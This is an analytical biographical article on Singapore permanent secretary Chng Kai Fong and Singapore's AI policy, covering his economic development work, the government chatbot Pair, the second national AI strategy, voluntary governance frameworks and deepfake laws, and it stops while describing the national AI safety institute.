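# Chng Kai Fong and Singapore's approach to artificial intelligence

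## Chng Kai Fong's career and what a permanent secretary answers for

Chng Kai Fong is a Singapore civil servant who has headed the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) since 1 April 2026. The ministry oversees the country's digital economy, media and the government's public communications, and sets much of Singapore's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The Public Service Division's *Retirement and Appointment of Head of Civil Service and Permanent Secretaries Changes* (2026) lists three titles for Chng: Permanent Secretary (Digital Development and Information), Permanent Secretary (Smart Nation) and Permanent Secretary (Cybersecurity). The last two belong to the Prime Minister's Office, where the Smart Nation group is responsible for the national digital programme.

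A permanent secretary is the most senior civil servant in a Singapore ministry, or in one part of its work. Under Article 34 of the Constitution, permanent secretaries supervise their departments subject to the general direction and control of the minister. The minister is an elected politician who decides policy, defends it in Parliament and usually announces it. The permanent secretary advises on the decision and answers to the minister for carrying it out. This work is wide-ranging. When Yong Ying-I retired in 2022 from the top post in the same ministry, the Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Retirements and Appointments* (2022) credited Yong with work on digital infrastructure, regulation and diplomacy, and with reorganising the ministry.

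Because of this division of labour, few speeches appear under Chng's name. In September 2026 the minister, Josephine Teo, argued on a United Nations platform that AI innovation should be measured by its effect on people (Lee Li Ying, 2026, *AI innovation should be measured by impact on people, Josephine Teo says*). A year earlier Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How, another politician in the ministry, told a computing society that about three in four workers use AI at work (Tan, 2025, *Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How at Singapore Computer Society Splash Forum*). Chng was already one of the ministry's permanent secretaries that month. Civil servants may well have helped to prepare both speeches, but both are attributed to the politicians who gave them.

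Chng has published a little under his own name, including an October 2023 essay on new technology in government. In a tongue-in-cheek letter to young officers in *How To Be A Miserable Public Officer*, Chng (2024) recommends envy, unreliability and refusing to learn from others, and never mentions AI. Most of his known remarks on industry and automation come from his years at the Economic Development Board (EDB), where, as head of an investment agency, he had to talk to reporters and foreign companies.

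### Early posts

The Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Appointments* (2021) records that Chng worked in the former Ministry of Information, Communications and the Arts, the Ministry of Home Affairs, the Civil Service College and the Ministry of Trade and Industry. Chng also worked for a private company, Shell Eastern Petroleum. The Org, a directory of organisations and their staff, dates this job to 2008–2010 and places Chng in the unit that planned Shell's downstream business, meaning the refining and sale of fuels.

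Chng then directed the Communications Group in the Prime Minister's Office. Chng was Principal Private Secretary to Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong from 1 September 2014 to 30 September 2017, according to dates from the Swedish Chamber of Commerce Singapore. The principal private secretary is a close official aide to the prime minister and does not run a ministry. No known statement by Chng on AI dates from this period.

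### The Economic Development Board, 2017 to 2021

EDB attracts investment and develops industries in Singapore. It works under the Ministry of Trade and Industry and offers companies information, introductions and access to government incentives. Chng was its managing director from 1 October 2017 to 3 October 2021, while Beh Swan Gin chaired the board. In that job, Chng helped choose which technologies Singapore tried to attract, but his role did not include writing rules for AI or running the government's own computer systems.

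EDB counts what companies promise. Fixed asset investment is the money they commit to new buildings and machinery. Total business expenditure is what they will add each year to running costs such as wages and rent. Expected jobs are those that will exist once the projects are fully in place. EDB's *Annual Report 2020/2021* gives these figures for the years of Chng's term, of which the first covers only its opening three months:

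| Year | Fixed asset investment (S$ billion) | Yearly business expenditure (S$ billion) | Expected jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9.4 | 6.5 | 22,481 |
| 2018 | 10.9 | 6.2 | 17,417 |
| 2019 | 15.2 | 9.0 | 32,814 |
| 2020 | 17.2 | 6.8 | 19,352 |

Chng arrived at EDB when investment was near a low point. The annual totals for 2016 and 2017 were the smallest from 2011 to 2020, and the total for 2020 was the largest. The Ministry of Trade and Industry wrote in its farewell notice, *New Managing Director at the Singapore Economic Development Board* (2021), that EDB had consistently met or exceeded its targets under Chng. It put the jobs expected from the 2018–2020 projects at 67,614, although EDB's yearly figures add up to 69,583.

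The targets were not very demanding. EDB aimed for S$8 billion to S$10 billion of fixed asset investment in each of these years, and EDB (2020) set the same range as its medium- to long-term goal. Investment had been at least S$9 billion every year since 2011. A few huge projects also affected the totals. In 2019 the gas company Linde alone committed S$1.9 billion, and the chipmaker Micron began an expansion worth several billion, according to Choo (2020), in *Big jump in investments in 2019 set to create 32,000 jobs*.

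At a press briefing in January 2020, Chng attributed the 2019 result to Singapore's place in a growing region, trust in its stability and the sophistication of its economy. Chng also forecast that 2020 would beat the target range because of projects already in the pipeline. Fixed asset investment did beat its range, despite the pandemic. EDB (2021) compared the result with a United Nations estimate that foreign direct investment worldwide fell 49% in the first half of 2020. The comparison makes Singapore look somewhat better than it should, because the UN estimate measures actual investment flows, while EDB's figure is for investment that companies have committed to make.

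Chng's main argument about technology was that it changes which industries a small country can host. At EDB's annual press conference in February 2019, Chng said that industries once thought unviable in Singapore were becoming possible, with cars as the chief example. EDB (2019) made self-driving vehicles and smart mobility one of its five priorities for the year, and hoped to build on companies' existing investments in AI, urban research and insurance.

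Chng explained the reasoning in more detail in an undated interview with the website The Worldfolio. He said Singapore's economy had gone through three phases: rapid industrialisation from 1961, the growth of modern services after a recession in the mid-1980s, and a turn to innovation after the global financial crisis. By the third phase, the country was running up against limits on land, labour and carbon. Singapore had once assembled cars for Ford, but car-making took up too much land to last. Self-driving vehicles made the industry worth reconsidering, because much of their value lies in semiconductors and software, and Singapore already had companies working on both. "Digital plays to our strengths," Chng said. Dyson's decision to build an electric car factory in Singapore had encouraged the country's car plans, but the company cancelled the project in October 2019.

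The same interview contains Chng's fullest known remarks on AI from the EDB years. Every country has an AI strategy, Chng said, so a government has to be "very sharp and specific" about where it has an advantage. Chng's candidate for Singapore was healthcare. The country has electronic medical records, and with enough of them doctors can use AI and data science. The data are clean and the health system is compact, so developers can quickly test whether a model works. Chng pointed to Discovery AI, a set of tools at the National University Health System that gathers patient data automatically to help doctors decide on treatment.

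Chng was promoting Singapore to foreign investors. He gave no results from Discovery AI and did not discuss patients' privacy or what happens when a model is wrong. But his argument was more exact than most promotion of the time, because he named one field and said why a small country might do well in it.

**Automation and jobs.** EDB (2018) expected factories to automate and promised to help companies retrain their workers for the new jobs. It also promoted the Smart Industry Readiness Index, which helps manufacturers judge their progress in digital production. EDB had developed the index with Siemens, McKinsey and the testing company TÜV SÜD, and in October 2020 it announced a partnership with the World Economic Forum to spread it abroad.

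At the January 2020 briefing, Chng said it would be easy for EDB to bring in only the jobs that add most value and pay best, but "not everyone is a programmer". Chng wanted jobs at different levels and in many industries, so that the economy could cope as industries rise and decline. Chng also praised a state programme that retrains mid-career professionals, and thought it had worked especially well in manufacturing. EDB classed 49% of the jobs expected from the 2019 projects as digital, meaning roles that use technologies such as AI or data analytics. Beh added that some of these would suit people with traditional backgrounds who were comfortable with digital tools.

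An executive at the video-call company Zoom told reporters that a small island receiving so many technology firms would at some point run out of talent. According to The Express Tribune, Chng replied that EDB tried to give companies a strong Singaporean workforce "complemented by a diverse foreign workforce".

Later figures cast some doubt on the hope that investment would bring many kinds of work. In 2020 electronics companies promised 38% of the fixed asset investment but only 9% of the jobs. For 2025, four years after Chng left, EDB reported S$14.2 billion of investment and 15,700 expected jobs. BritCham Singapore's *Singapore netted bigger haul of $14.2b in investments in 2025* called this the lowest level of job creation since at least 2016 and attributed it to automation in new factories and productivity gains from AI in services. Chng had argued for variety in jobs rather than a particular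 number, so the decline does not refute his argument, but it makes that variety harder to provide.

Singapore published its first National AI Strategy in November 2019, midway through Chng's term. The goal was for the country to be a leader in developing and using scalable AI by 2030, starting with five national projects in freight planning, municipal services, predicting and managing chronic disease, education, and border clearance. The strategy came from the Smart Nation side of government, not from EDB. Chng's interest in medical AI fits the chronic disease project, but no comment by Chng on the strategy itself has been found.

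### The digital posts, 2021 to 2026

Chng moved from EDB to the digital side of government on 4 October 2021, and has stayed there since. The work falls under three bodies, and Chng's share in each has changed several times:

| From | Smart Nation group | Ministry (MCI, renamed MDDI in July 2024) | Cybersecurity, Prime Minister's Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2021 | Second Permanent Secretary | No post | No post |
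| 1 April 2022 | Second Permanent Secretary | Second Permanent Secretary | Second Permanent Secretary |
| 1 May 2023 | Permanent Secretary (Development) | Permanent Secretary (Development) | Permanent Secretary (Development) |
| 1 October 2023 | No post | Permanent Secretary (Development) | Permanent Secretary (Development) |
| 1 November 2023 | No post | Permanent Secretary (Information and Development) | Permanent Secretary (Development) |
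| 1 October 2025 | Permanent Secretary (Development) | Permanent Secretary (Development) | Permanent Secretary (Development) |
| 1 April 2026 | Permanent Secretary | Permanent Secretary | Permanent Secretary |

At first Chng was second to Ng Chee Khern in what was then the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group. The post covered the national digital programme and the government's own use of technology. The Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI) was responsible for media, telecommunications and guidance to private companies on AI. Chng had no role there until April 2022, when Joseph Leong became permanent secretary of all three bodies, with Chng as second in each. Some later official biographies, including the one in the Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Appointments* of July 2023, date Chng's communications and cybersecurity posts to 2021, but the announcement made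 at the time, in February 2022, is more reliable.

The Public Service Division's March 2023 *Permanent Secretary Appointments* dropped the word "second" from Chng's titles and added "development", but did not explain what the new word covered. Leong kept the same titles without the added word. On 1 October 2023 Chng gave up the Smart Nation post, and Augustin Lee, until then head of the state pension fund, became second permanent secretary there. Chng therefore held no Smart Nation office when the government launched its second national AI strategy, NAIS 2.0, on 4 December 2023. The division's October 2023 *Permanent Secretary Appointments* had added "information" to Chng's title at the ministry, whose information work includes public communications and teaching people to judge what they read.

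MCI became MDDI on 8 July 2024. The Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Appointments* (2024) changed Chng's title only to match the ministry's new name. Chng's responsibilities next changed on 1 October 2025, when Chng took over Augustin Lee's Smart Nation portfolio, as the Division's *Permanent Secretary Appointments* (2025) had announced that August. On the same day, under the Division's *New Permanent Secretary Appointment and Changes In Permanent Secretary Appointments*, Chng handed the information side of the ministry to Tan Chye Hee, a former director of the Internal Security Department.

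Leong left for the Ministry of Defence on 1 April 2026, and Chng took over all three of his posts. Foo Chi Hsia, a diplomat, became second permanent secretary for digital development and Smart Nation. Until then, Chng had always shared responsibility for these bodies with a colleague who held the more senior title, which is another reason not to treat their policies from before 2026 as Chng's own.

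Chng also chairs the Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds digital services and tools for the government. Its chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, leads the management team. Bernard Toh is both a deputy secretary in MDDI and a deputy chief executive of GovTech. GovTech's *Our team* page, which the agency updated on 19 October 2026, still lists Chng as Permanent Secretary (Information and Development), a title that lapsed on 1 October 2025.

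## From 2021 to 2023: generative AI in government and the second national strategy

During Chng's first year on the digital side of government, generative AI (software that writes text or makes images on request) was still a matter for specialists. It reached ordinary offices after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Over the next year or so, the government gave its officers a chatbot of their own, issued rules for using it and launched a new national AI strategy. In a signed essay on technology in government from the same period, Chng argued that new tools would free officers' time only if the civil service also changed its rules and habits.

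### Pair and the rules for officers

Pair, the government's chatbot, started at a hackathon. Five people from Open Government Products, a government software team, built it as a plug-in for Word documents, according to the team's *Pioneering AI Solutions for Public Good*. Security rules kept officers from using ChatGPT over the internet, so the team built a "wrapper" around it with help from Microsoft and OpenAI, as He Ruimin, the ministry's Chief AI Officer, recalled in ETHOS's *Putting Our Feet to The Fire* (2025).

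In February 2023, Janil Puthucheary, the minister in charge of GovTech, told Parliament that officers could use Pair to summarise long documents, explore ideas and write more clearly (Puthucheary, 2023, *Implication if civil servants use ChatGPT*). The supplier had agreed to keep government information confidential. Officers would still write highly sensitive documents without the tool, and they would remain responsible for whatever they wrote with it. Between April and June, seven agencies and then 5,000 officers tried Pair, and Open Government Products opened it to all public officers the next quarter.

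In early May, MCI emailed guidelines to all civil servants. The guidelines barred officers from entering sensitive information into chatbots and required them to check the output for accuracy and copyright problems, The Straits Times reported in *Public officers allowed to use ChatGPT and other AI* (2023). The government was slower to offer such chatbots to citizens. The minister wanted to spend time experimenting and testing first (Teo, *Leverage new AI technologies in Government services*, 2023).

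Ong Li Min and Jason Grant Allen, researchers at Singapore Management University (SMU), doubted that making each officer responsible would be enough. SMU (2023) summarised their commentary in The Straits Times of 6 July 2023 as a call for safeguards and good sense. In a longer version, *ChatGPT and the public service*, Ong and Allen (2023) warned that language models can give seriously flawed answers in an authoritative tone. They accepted such tools for summaries and first drafts, but ruled out using them to determine which law applies or to decide a citizen's application. They also expected that people would have to check far more facts.

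Ong and Allen also worried about accountability. In a large organisation it is already difficult to trace a decision to one person, which scholars call the problem of many hands. Using a chatbot for part of the work makes this harder. They thought the government's rule might settle some questions, but that building AI into public services would need more detailed thought.

The government's reply appeared on 15 July. Weng Wanyi, director of the National AI Office in the Prime Minister's Office, signed it rather than Chng. In *Public service will manage risks of using AI*, Weng (2023) agreed that Ong and Allen had spotted both the problems and the potential. Weng repeated that every officer is responsible for their own work, promised extra care with services that deal with the public, and disclosed that Pair had helped to improve the letter. Weng did not address how this responsibility applies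 when several officers and a model all contribute to a decision about somebody's benefits or permit, which is a harder case than a letter with one signatory.

### Chng's essay of October 2023

Chng wrote *Sharpening the Public Service* (2023) for ETHOS, a journal of Singapore's Civil Service College. Only a few sentences are about AI. The paper is mainly about what Chng calls bloat, the tendency of governments to add layers and procedures as they take on new work. Because of social media, for example, every agency now has to engage the public, even at weekends. Economic policy now has to take account of security and sustainability, so more ministries have to agree on each decision. As the layers multiply, decisions get slower and worse, and the people who make policy lose touch with those who carry it out.

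As a first remedy, Chng suggested that the civil service might need a smaller pool of experts instead of the traditional pyramid with many junior officers at the bottom. He drew on the example of large technology companies, which had laid off thousands of workers over the previous year, yet their products still worked. Chng concluded that they had hired too many people during the pandemic. Apple had hired more carefully, and he had heard that two or three very experienced people manage its whole supply chain.

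Smaller teams can cope only if there is less to do, so Chng wanted agencies to review their whole chain of work and decide what to simplify and what to automate. He wrote that AI could already transcribe meetings and that ChatGPT could summarise notes. Specialist agencies could go further, for instance by using machine learning to summarise court judgments for the Attorney-General's Chambers or to draw up contracts. Chng did not predict how much time these uses would save, and he did not mention Pair, although every officer could use it by then.

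"Technology has so far created much more work for us than saved it," Chng wrote. He put much of the blame on the government's habit of bending its operations to fit its policies instead of simplifying the policies. On security, for example, it writes complex rules and then builds "a whole industry" to check that officers follow them. Chng preferred to trust employees more and to test systems by attacking them deliberately. He also thought that ready-made software already met 90% of the government's needs, so agencies should adjust their rules to allow it and handle the rest separately. If sensitive data were moved off work laptops, he argued, officers could use the full web and many more commercial services.

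Finally, Chng asked what officers should do with the time they saved. Officers with too many messages and decisions fall back on habit and instinct, and their judgement will not improve if efficiency only makes them process more. Chng wanted fewer formal meetings and protected time for concentrated work, so that officers could ask whether they should be doing something different altogether. He accepted that this would mean dropping some programmes, "a difficult but necessary pill to swallow". The bank DBS had closed many branches but kept staff available to customers on screen, which Chng took as a sign that a service could become leaner without getting worse.

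The diagnosis is more convincing than the business comparisons. A product's performance in the months after a layoff is weak evidence of how well it will work years later, and the Apple story is hearsay. A company can also drop a product or customer more easily than a government can stop serving a citizen. The plan is somewhat at odds with itself too, because Chng expected innovation to come largely from junior and front-line officers, the group that a top-heavy civil service would shrink. He did not explain where the next generation of experts would learn the work.

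Chng also left out the work of checking. Under the May guidelines, officers had to vet everything a chatbot wrote, and Ong and Allen expected that burden to grow. Their concern may support Chng's case for a smaller, more expert workforce, since experienced people are better at spotting plausible mistakes. But checking takes time, so the time saved on a draft overstates the real gain.

Joseph Leong, then the senior permanent secretary at the ministry, took up some of the same questions in *AI in the Public Service* (2025), also in ETHOS. Leong agreed that the larger gains would come from going beyond new tools to change how agencies work. He was more systematic than Chng about rules, proposing to sort uses by risk, with lighter rules for the low-risk majority, stronger protection for critical services, and judgement by agency leaders in between. He also gave much more space to governance and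 possible harms, while Chng said more about staff numbers and programmes the government should give up.

Leong's article also shows how slowly the rules changed. By January 2025 the government had relaxed its IT rulebook for low-risk applications, but separating sensitive work from ordinary internet use, which Chng had described as under way in 2023, would take another one to two years. In the meantime, Open Government Products had to build an email version of Pair for officers whose computers were cut off from the internet. About 1,100 officers were using it by early 2024.

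### Did Pair save time?

Pair had more than 11,000 users in over 100 agencies within two months (GovTech, *Pair*). In May 2025, Teo put regular users at over 50,000, a third of all public officers (*Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at SCS Gala Dinner*, 2025). That November, MDDI (2025) told Parliament that about 80% of the government's 150,000 officers had used Pair. This figure includes anyone who tried it once, so it is not comparable with Teo's count of regular users. Open Government Products counted 78,517 monthly users around the end of 2025, roughly half the workforce.

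Evidence of benefit is much weaker. Along with its monthly user count, the Pair team claimed 832,280 hours saved per month. That is exactly 10.6 hours per user, so the team probably multiplied the number of users by a fixed average. A later quarterly report card, Open Government Products' *Pair*, estimates savings of 75 minutes per task and 1.51 million hours per month, but gives no method for either number. The monthly total equals the working time of nearly 9,000 full-time staff. Savings that large should show up in staffing or output, but the government has published no evidence of either. The same report card says that most officers use AI "only for basic tasks like search and rewriting", which is hard to reconcile with saving over an hour per task.

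Pair is cheap. It costs $10.40 per active user per month, according to the report card, so it would pay for itself by saving each user well under an hour a month. It is unclear whether it does more than that. When a member of Parliament asked in August 2026 how the government measures productivity gains from AI, MDDI (2026) replied that almost 70% of officers regularly use AI tools and that agencies assess the benefits themselves, but gave no measured gain in time or quality.

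A more concrete result comes from another tool, the AI in the government's ServiceSG call centres. GovTech's chief technology officer said in GovInsider's *Government’s role important to ensure use of AI for public good* that it let staff handle 40% more calls and freed 750 hours per agent to serve citizens. This is a real gain if the figures hold, but the time went into answering more calls. Chng hoped officers would use some of their saved time to think, and nobody appears to have measured whether they do.

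### The second National AI Strategy

Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister, launched NAIS 2.0 on 4 December 2023, two months after Chng's essay appeared. Its vision is "AI for the Public Good, for Singapore and the World". MDDI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2 to uplift Singapore's social and economic potential* (2023) divides this vision into two goals. "Excellence" means becoming very good at a few kinds of AI, including uses in public health and climate change. "Empowerment" means helping people and businesses use AI with confidence and judgement.

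The government planned to pursue both goals over three to five years through 15 actions, grouped under ten "enablers":

| Enabler | Main commitments |
|---|---|
| Industry | Attract corporate AI centres and support start-ups |
| Government | Raise the productivity of the public service |
| Research | Update national research plans and keep a lead in selected areas |
| Talent | Recruit top researchers and expand the pool of AI practitioners to 15,000 |
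| Capabilities | Help businesses adopt AI and train workers sector by sector |
| Placemaking | Set up a site where people who work on AI can meet |
| Compute | Bring much more high-performance computing to Singapore |
| Data | Develop privacy technology and open government data for public-interest projects |
| Trusted environment | Update rules and guidance, and raise security standards |
| Leader in thought and action | Work with other countries on AI innovation and governance |

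The target of 15,000 practitioners is the only numerical one among the 15 actions. The Government of Singapore's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023) defines practitioners as technology workers who can create and deploy AI systems in organisations. It distinguishes them from "creators", the leading researchers, and "users", everyone who works with finished products. The government planned to reach the target by expanding an apprenticeship programme, retraining workers and staying open to foreign talent. According to Teo, the starting point was 5,000. She estimated in May 2025 that the pool had grown by nearly 25% in "the last year or so". Tripling the number in five years takes growth of just under 25% a year, so Singapore was roughly on pace. Meeting the target would mean a larger supply of skilled people, but would not by itself show that their work serves the public good.

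The 2019 strategy had centred on five national projects. OECD's *National AI Strategy 2.0* (2025) lists three changes in the second strategy. AI went from a useful opportunity to something people must know. The ambition went from local to global, with Singapore contributing products and breakthroughs that other countries value. The government also moved from flagship projects to whole systems, because individual projects would not spread AI widely enough. Generative AI was a large part of the reason. He Ruimin explained to ETHOS that a person can use a laptop to build a program that recognises handwriting, while generative AI takes far more coordination because it depends on specialised chips, worldwide data and large companies.

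The government promised "pro-innovation" rules with appropriate guardrails, and stricter treatment for riskier uses. For example, a system that helps choose job candidates would need more care than one that improves a video game. The strategy also acknowledged fears about loss of control and existential risk, and committed Singapore to work with partners on alignment, meaning research on making AI systems act as people intend. It gave first priority to the more immediate problems of unreliable or biased models, scams, cyberattacks and disinformation.

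Chng is not known to have commented on NAIS 2.0. Much of the preparation probably took place before he left the Smart Nation group that October, but no public document describes his part in it. Like his essay, the strategy's plans for government include automation and encouraging officers to use AI. They add central funding and training for all officers, but leave out his proposals for a smaller, more senior workforce and for dropping programmes.

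## From 2024 to March 2026: AI rules, safety research and deepfakes

Singapore had promised "pro-innovation" rules in NAIS 2.0. Over the next two years it relied mainly on existing laws, added narrow ones on election deepfakes and online abuse, and published voluntary guides and testing tools. It did not pass one overarching AI law. MDDI oversaw much of this work with its agency the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and telecommunications and develops the digital industry.

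Chng held the ministry's information post for most of this period. The only public event known to have featured him then was a July 2025 dinner for corporate supporters of the Institute of Policy Studies, a Singapore think tank. The Institute of Policy Studies (2025) advertised a talk on the ministry's role in digital transformation and mentioned AI, cyber threats, public communication and trust. No record has been found of what Chng said there, or of any statement by him on the election deepfake law, the online safety law, the government's AI testing tools or its digital forum for small states.

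### Old laws and voluntary guides

Ethos' *Governing AI* (2025) sets out the official position. The government did not think it could foresee every risk, and worried that a premature law would be ineffective or have drawbacks. It would keep reviewing whether Singapore needed a "horizontal" law, one covering AI in every sector. Many existing laws apply regardless of the technology used. For example, the authorities can order a correction to a false statement online whether a person or a model wrote it, and threatening to spread someone's intimate images is a crime even if AI played no part.

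The Model AI Governance Framework is the best known of the voluntary guides. The Personal Data Protection Commission, Singapore's privacy regulator, published it in January 2019 and revised it a year later. Its two principles are that AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should be safe for people, with human intervention where necessary. A self-assessment guide, a collection of examples and a guide to redesigning jobs help organisations apply the framework.

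Generative AI added risks that the first two editions had not covered, so the government issued a separate framework for it in 2024. The 2024 framework has nine parts: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing, security, content provenance (ways to show where a text or image came from), safety research, and AI for the public good. In January 2026, the government issued a version for AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with little human direction. Under this version, organisations should limit in advance what an agent can do, make specific people accountable for it, add technical controls and tell users how to use it responsibly. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia describes the version's purpose as helping organisations manage more independent systems while keeping human oversight.

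IMDA's AI Verify is a set of software tests and process checks that companies can use to assess their own AI systems against 11 principles, such as transparency and repeatability. It produces a report on how the system performed, not a certificate of safety. IMDA built AI Verify for older kinds of AI and later added Project Moonshot for language models. Teo (2025) explained in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at HLP (AI)* that Moonshot combines benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad answers. IMDA also runs an "assurance sandbox" that pairs specialist testers with companies deploying generative AI.

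### What a bank must do before it launches a chatbot

Suppose a bank wants to put a generative AI chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about loans. No AI law obliges it to get a licence, but legal duties and voluntary advice both apply along the way:

| Step | Binding | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Using customers' records | Personal Data Protection Act, which limits how organisations collect, use and disclose personal data | Privacy regulator's advice on applying the Act to AI |
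| Testing before launch | Financial regulator's notices on technology risk, which are not specific to AI | Framework for generative AI; Project Moonshot |
| Protecting the system from attack | Financial regulator's notice on basic cybersecurity | Cyber Security Agency's guidelines on securing AI |
| Dealing with a harmful answer | Contract law and the law of negligence | Framework's advice on reporting incidents |

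The financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), also issues guidelines that fall between the two columns. It already had principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, and in November 2025 it consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk. Breaching an MAS guideline is not an offence, but MAS considers how well a firm follows its guidelines when it assesses the firm's risk. A bank therefore has a stronger reason to comply than a shop with the same chatbot.

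If a bank's chatbot misstates a fee and a customer loses money, the customer can sue. Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) point out in *Governing intelligence* that Singapore has no product liability law, so claimants have to rely on contract, negligence and statutes such as the Sale of Goods Act. To prove negligence, the customer would have to show that the bank failed to take reasonable care. Having run voluntary tests could therefore help the bank defend itself.

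Companies can also make the guides binding on one another. Lim How Khang, who teaches law and computer science at Singapore Management University, expects customers, insurers and government buyers to start asking for evidence of testing (Lim, in *Assurance as Infrastructure*). A software firm might then have to follow the Model Framework to sell the bank its chatbot.

### The case for this approach

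Its supporters argue first that people adopt technology they trust. Tang (2025) reported that Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a Singapore conference in May 2025 that AI safety measures were like seat belts, which made drivers more confident without holding back the car industry. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo (2026) compared people using AI to a family buying a couch from IKEA. The family relies on the company to have tested the couch, and people using AI are no better able to test AI themselves.

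Both comparisons are good arguments for safety, but not for leaving it voluntary. Seat belts became universal largely because governments required them, and Teo herself went on to ask where AI requirements should be mandatory. It is also unclear how much the guides have increased trust. Allen and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 210 people in which over 67% had used generative AI, and 69% of those users described a positive experience. The survey was small, but it shows that at least some of the goodwill came before the framework for generative AI.

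The second argument is that risks differ by sector. Lim writes that most harm occurs when a system enters a particular setting, such as a bank, clinic or workplace, and that the regulator there can see and weigh it. Singapore's health regulator, for instance, waives the usual licensing and registration when selected public healthcare institutions use AI medical software they have developed. In exchange, clinicians must oversee the software, and the institutions must vouch for their quality systems and notify the regulator before using it. These conditions would make little sense for a loan chatbot. This is a strong argument for specialist regulators, although a country could have both specialist regulators and a general law.

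The third argument is that practical testing works better than broad rules or bans. Teo warned in February 2026 that badly targeted requirements could slow innovation and give citizens a "false promise" of protection. Lim adds that testing shows regulators what works before they make it compulsory. Allen and colleagues think legislation on AI in general is probably the hardest kind of regulation to get right, partly because AI is so difficult to define.

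All of this is plausible, but so far it rests on judgement rather than results. Tests cover only the risks their designers thought of, and a weak test can give a false sense of protection as easily as a weak law can. Teo accepts that today's tools have shortcomings but thinks it more practical to use them while improving them. *Governing AI* calls AI Verify "by no means a perfect tool".

### Who has to comply?

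Allen and colleagues class Singapore's approach as "quasi-regulation", in which a government influences companies without making formal rules. One objection is that the Model Framework is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. The least careful companies are probably also the least likely to volunteer for tests.

Lim answers that the voluntary guides supplement laws that Singapore enforces. The privacy regulator imposed penalties totalling S$1 million over a cyberattack that breached patient records at SingHealth, a public healthcare group. In July 2025, MAS imposed penalties totalling S$27.45 million on nine financial institutions over their controls against money laundering. Neither case was about AI, so they show that Singapore's regulators punish companies, but not that existing law will catch a failure specific to AI.

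The orders under the Online Criminal Harms Act, a 2023 law against online crime, are more relevant. The authorities issued the first directive of its kind to Meta in September 2025 over impersonation scams, and three more to Meta, Apple and Google by early 2026. Parliament can also act fast when it finds a gap in the law, as it did with election deepfakes.

This answer is convincing for harms with an identifiable victim and a company that Singapore can hold responsible. Lim concedes that it is weaker for a failure in an underlying AI model, or for an AI-enabled cyberattack from abroad, because there may be no responsible company in Singapore and no obvious regulator. In this period, Singapore had no general legal requirement for developers to test their most powerful models before release. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, the government intends to strengthen safeguards for such models gradually.

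### Deepfakes and online abuse

At Davos in January 2024, Teo called deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people) an "assault on the infrastructure of fact". She put them at the extreme end of a spectrum of AI uses, where strong legal measures might be necessary (Borneo Bulletin's *Singapore urges global law against deepfakes* (2024)). The ministry introduced a bill on election deepfakes on 9 September 2024 (MDDI's *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* (2024)), and Parliament passed it on 15 October.

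The law bans digitally generated or manipulated online election advertising that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do. The ban applies only from the issue of the writ, the formal order that starts an election, until polls close. It does not cover fakes of people who are not candidates (Mothership, 2024). Candidates can ask for a review of suspect content, and the official in charge of the election can order corrective action (Rajah & Tann Asia). A social media company that disobeys an order faces a fine of up to S$1 million.

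Carol Soon of the Institute of Policy Studies pointed to a related danger in The Straits Times (2024). Once voters know that deepfakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine but embarrassing video as a fake. This is known as the "liar's dividend". The law offers some protection, because a candidate who knowingly makes a false declaration when asking for a review can be fined or lose the seat. But a candidate can still publicly call a genuine video fake without asking for a review.

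Singapore held its first general election under the law in May 2025. Teo said afterwards that the country had largely avoided a surge of malicious deepfakes, although a nine-day campaign left little time to correct any that appeared (Marketing-Interactive's *Laws alone not enough to combat deepfakes and misinformation, says minister*). One election without a surge is weak evidence that the law works. The government had also run a public education campaign about deepfakes beforehand, and it uses commercial and in-house detection tools, according to MDDI. There is no good way to tell which of these measures helped, or whether anyone was planning a serious attack.

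Outside election periods, the government must rely on its general laws against falsehoods and online crime. In May 2026 the opposition politician Sylvia Lim asked how it decides that a deepfake of a political office-holder is too obviously fake to need a correction, and whether it tests this on vulnerable groups first (MDDI (2026)). Relying on these laws is difficult because somebody has to judge when a fake is convincing enough to use them, and a video that officials recognise as fake may still fool an elderly viewer.

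Parliament passed the second new law, the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, in November 2025. By then Singapore had so many laws on online harm that the Institute of Policy Studies (2025) had published a scheme for sorting them by sender, message, channel and receiver.

This law protects ordinary people year-round. Online services had long argued that they do not create the harmful images their users post. Teo accepted this but said that services now have a duty to remove such content once notified. Victims can also sue. According to Petir's *Trust and safety for Singaporeans in the age of generative AI* (2026), on the ruling party's website, a new Online Safety Commission would be able to order that harmful content be disabled or restrict a perpetrator's account.

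A duty to act only after receiving a notice comes too late to stop the first copies from spreading. Chew Han Ei, a researcher at the Institute of Policy Studies, made a similar criticism of TikTok's removal of a hashtag that promoted extreme dieting. Chew argued that harmful material resurfaces under new names before regulators can respond, so platforms should also change their design, for example by showing such posts to fewer people and giving parents better controls.

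### The safety institute and the Singapore Consensus

Singapore turned to research to make AI models themselves safer, since rules about content do little to achieve that. In May 2024 the government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as the Singapore AI Safety Institute. Lam Kwok Yan, a professor at the university, is its executive director (Nanyang Technological University). The institute studies how to evaluate AI systems and make them more trustworthy, but it cannot license models or keep them off the market.

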